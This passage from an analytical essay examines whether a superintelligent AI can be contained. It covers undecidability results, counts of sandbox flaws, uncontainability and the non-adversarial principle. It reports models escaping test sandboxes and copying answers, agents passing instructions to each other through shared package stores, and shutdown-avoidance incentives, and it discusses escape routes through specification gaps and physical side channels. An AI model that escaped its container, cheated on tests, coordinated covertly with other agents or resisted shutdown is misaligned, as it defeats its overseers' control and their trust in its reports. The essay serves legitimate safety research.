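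The proof is correct, but its conclusion about containment depends on an unusually demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. A real container can block some harmless runs too. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that allows only what it can show to be safe, and so sometimes refuses a safe request. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can help, and expect at best a small but positive error rate. They don't consider that all the errors could be unnecessary refusals.

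The proof also assumes that a harmful action is available to the program, as Alfonseca and colleagues state. Step 2 fails without one. Step 3 treats T as harmless because it is isolated, and a container is meant to isolate the whole AI system in the same way. For example, a gate that sends messages only to host A compares two names, without having to predict whether the program behind it will stop or what that program's goals are.

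Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate one version of this objection, replying that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and that a superintelligence wouldn't be one. That is a good reason not to expect a proof about the AI, but a builder can instead verify the container, which can be as small and restricted as the builder likes. The seL4 proof, for example, holds no matter what the programs running on the kernel do.

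The theorem is more about releasing a system than containing it. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a perfect container in which experts test a superintelligent system to decide whether to release it. They prove that no procedure could make that decision correctly for every possible system. Rice's theorem, a more general result, implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is superintelligent, so builders may not know when they need their strongest container.

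The same limit affects output. A gate can check where a message goes, but not whether its contents will eventually hurt someone. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that an AI system attach a machine-checkable proof to each answer. The checker then only has to examine that proof, and can reject any answer without a valid one. Undecidability means that some good answers will have no proof, but it doesn't make a checked proof less reliable. But the method needs an exact definition of what an answer must satisfy, and nobody has one for "does no harm".

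*Busy beavers* are very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues use them to show how hard it is to judge even tiny programs. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with only five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. This is consistent with undecidability, which rules out only a single method that works for every size. But an AI system is vastly larger than a five-state machine, so the pessimism about judging one from its code still looks justified.

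### How many flaws are left to find

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think that existing sandboxes could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence, or that they ever would. Their doubt about the sandboxes of the time is well supported, but having no reason to expect improvement doesn't prove that the flaws will never run out. They also wanted a container that experts could eventually trust after enough independent review, and would accept a few simple repairs along the way, which suggests they didn't think the flaws were endless.

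The incidents of 2026 can't settle the question, because the models may not have needed superior intelligence. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could escape such a sandbox and attack most networks. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a sandbox based on the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework and copied test answers from the internet, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

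A program of fixed length has a finite number of flaws relative to its specification. Suppose it starts with N flaws, and the defenders find and repair each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none remain is p^N:

| Flaws at the start | Defenders find 90% | Defenders find 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% |

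The chance that no flaws remain depends mainly on the expected number left, N(1 − p), where N is the number of flaws and p is the probability of finding each one. Ten flaws with a 90% chance of finding each, and a hundred flaws with a 99% chance, both leave one on average, so the chance that none remain is about the same. Making the interface ten times smaller can therefore help as much as cutting the share of flaws missed to a tenth. Amazon reduced the interface when it replaced QEMU with the much smaller Firecracker.

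Builders don't know N or p, so they can't calculate this chance for a real product. A formal proof avoids the problem because it rules out violations of the specification, provided its assumptions hold. Nine tenths of seL4's known defects remained until people attempted such a proof.

This argument also requires the code to stop changing. Copy Fail and the KVM flaw of November 2026 both came from changes to existing code. A kernel has a finite number of flaws at any moment, but it will never run out of them if changes add flaws as fast as fixes remove them.

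Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made flaws cheap to find, but repairs still reach machines slowly. Finding PwnEscape cost less than $700 in model use, while the repair for Copy Fail hadn't reached Ubuntu's users after eight weeks. A developer who runs one container can move faster by patching it directly and stopping all tests until the patch is in place, which a cloud company with thousands of customers can't easily do.

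Defenders have some advantages, since they can read all of their container's code, search it for flaws as long as they like without setting off an alarm, and delete features nobody needs. But the model best able to find the remaining flaws may be the new one they are trying to contain. If they use it, it can report some flaws and withhold others. If they use an older model they trust more, they are searching with a weaker model than the one inside. Proofs avoid this problem because a proof that passes a sound checker is valid no matter who wrote it. When code is small enough to prove correct, the contained system's skill at finding bugs loses most of its value, but Linux is far too large for this.

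### Effects missing from the designers' model

A proof that a system is contained covers only what its model describes, and a superior system may think of a strategy that the model leaves out. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can do. A chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a beginner playing against it, although the beginner knows that it won't do anything surprising away from the board.

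A stronger version of the argument applies to domains whose rules people don't fully know. *Advanced agent properties*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, compares people in this position to someone from the 11th century looking at a modern blueprint. People in this position might not recognize the system's solution even if someone described it to them in advance. The post *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* suggests that even an AI thrown into a black hole might use unknown physics to get information out.

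However, every agent can be contained in some domains. An article on the forum LessWrong points out that everyone can foresee all the options in tic-tac-toe, at least if there is no real opponent to manipulate. Designers can use this because they choose much of the domain in which the system acts. For example, they can restrict a system to picking from 32 prepared messages. Whether it can get around that limit depends on what the designers have misunderstood about the container.

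Greater intelligence helps a system exploit flaws in code, as the UK institute's tests on Zero Energy suggest. A system that can read more code and combine more small errors will find ways to escape that a weaker one misses. But a proof can rule out these flaws in a small program.

It also helps a system exploit flaws in **specifications**, where the container enforces a rule perfectly but the rule permits something harmful. The system only needs to think of a use for its permissions that the builders overlooked, and a proof makes those permissions more dependable. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). In a passage that Willison quotes, he observes that agents in separate sandboxes during training runs left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and that the instructions changed what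 the recipients did. If people's personal agents did the same through email or shared documents, he sees the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from victim to victim. Every sandbox could enforce its own rules while the worm spread through channels that all of them allowed. On this argument, isolating agents individually isn't sufficient if they can still write to each other.

For flaws in the **physical model**, the advantage is less clear. Some threats that once sounded far-fetched use ordinary physics in an unexpected way, such as making hardware without a radio transmit radio signals. A more intelligent system could well find more of these. Intelligence helps less with discovering new physics, which also takes experiments, and a contained system has few instruments beyond its own clock and hardware. *The Power of Intelligence* also describes limits on prediction that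 no amount of intelligence removes. In a chaotic system, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until nobody can predict large movements, so a contained system can't plan a long chain of such events in detail. Builders can also weaken effects they haven't thought of by keeping other equipment far away, though they can't be sure this covers all of them.

Intelligence probably helps a system exploit flaws in people, too, though the evidence is poor. Gatekeepers won some of the informal AI-box games. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites those wins as a reason not to dismiss containment altogether, but adds that they were not a robust defense. Builders can't patch people, but they can limit what people read and require several of them to agree.

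*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that containment can fail even if the AI manipulates no one. Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. She will have to carry out steps she doesn't understand, so the AI effectively acts in the world through her. An AI that can't affect anything is safe but useless, and people give up that safety when they use it.

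Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this argument to its conclusion in a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice keeps adding restrictions until the AI produces only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Bob concedes that this "might actually work" but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. LessWrong's *Boxed AI* describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate its operators but that still carries important information.

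This is a much weaker claim than that no container can hold. It also understates one use of the proof-only box. "This hypervisor's code meets this specification" is a theorem that builders could choose in advance, and they would need only one bit of output. A system that could safely deliver that bit would help them build the next container, which could allow more useful work. Bob says that most of the work in his own field is thinking up theorems, not proving them. His point would apply here too, because people would still have to write the specification. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* looks for wider uses through *interactive proofs*, in which a checker questions a more powerful prover until it can be confident of the answer. This also works only for problems people can state mathematically.

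### Is a search for the way out already a failure?

Yudkowsky's other objection is that a developer shouldn't run a system that looks for ways to escape. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* is that an advanced AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators. The developers' choices determine everything the computer does. If it is searching for a way to defeat their safeguards, they have already made a mistake, even if the search finds nothing, because they have built a system whose parts work against each other.

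The article describes an air gap as an attempt to ensure that an AI system's search for ways to reach the internet finds none. This requires the designers to anticipate every route, though the search may cover kinds of strategy they have never considered. Even if they blocked every route, they could rarely be confident that they had. They should first try to build a system that would do nothing harmful online if it suddenly got access.

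Arbital still recommends the air gap as a backup, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't expect it to. Arbital argues that an attempted escape should likewise astonish the developers and send them looking for the assumption that failed, which is good advice for anyone building a containment system.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to follow the principle. Arbital calls this a major open problem and illustrates it with a shutdown button. A system told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Each fix seems to create another conflict. If the designers give the system the goal of obeying the button, it may try to influence whether people press it. If they give it the goal of shutting down once the button is pressed, it may first create another program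 to finish the job.

Developers of current models don't write the searches a model carries out. Training produces them, and the developers learn about them largely by testing, so they may be responsible for everything in the computer without knowing what is there. Until they know, they need somewhere to run the untrusted system, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted containers. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* argues that people may have no choice but to study unsafe systems this way. It proposes careful sandboxing, strict control of resources, and perhaps letting no data in while the system runs.

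Some tests require a search for flaws. The models that reached Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test that, according to InfoCom, gives agents 898 real software vulnerabilities to turn into working attacks. Developers can't measure that skill in a system that never looks for a way past a barrier. They can try to limit the search to the test's targets, but in July it extended to the container.

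Few people now argue that either containment or better-behaved models would be enough alone. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* holds that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research and investment. In October 2026, 499 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter that asked for work on both containment and model behavior. They want developers to air-gap models that can carry out cyberattacks by default, and to give models that stay connected permissions that reflect how poorly people can predict what they will do.

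The two approaches can also support each other. Green's worm needs agents that follow instructions from strangers, so a model that refused such instructions would stop the worm from spreading where separate sandboxes can't. In the other direction, Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that restricting an AI's options makes bad behavior less likely to succeed, among other benefits. A system that expects to fail, and to lose something by failing, may not try. Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle to this approach is that people can't block strategies they can't imagine.

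Unlike a molten reactor core, an AI system whose design has failed might study its container. A backup container matters only once the design has failed, so builders who accept the non-adversarial principle still need one that can withstand a deliberate search, at least for a time. Yampolskiy asks for little more than this in his essay for IAI. He thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes better protocols will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.
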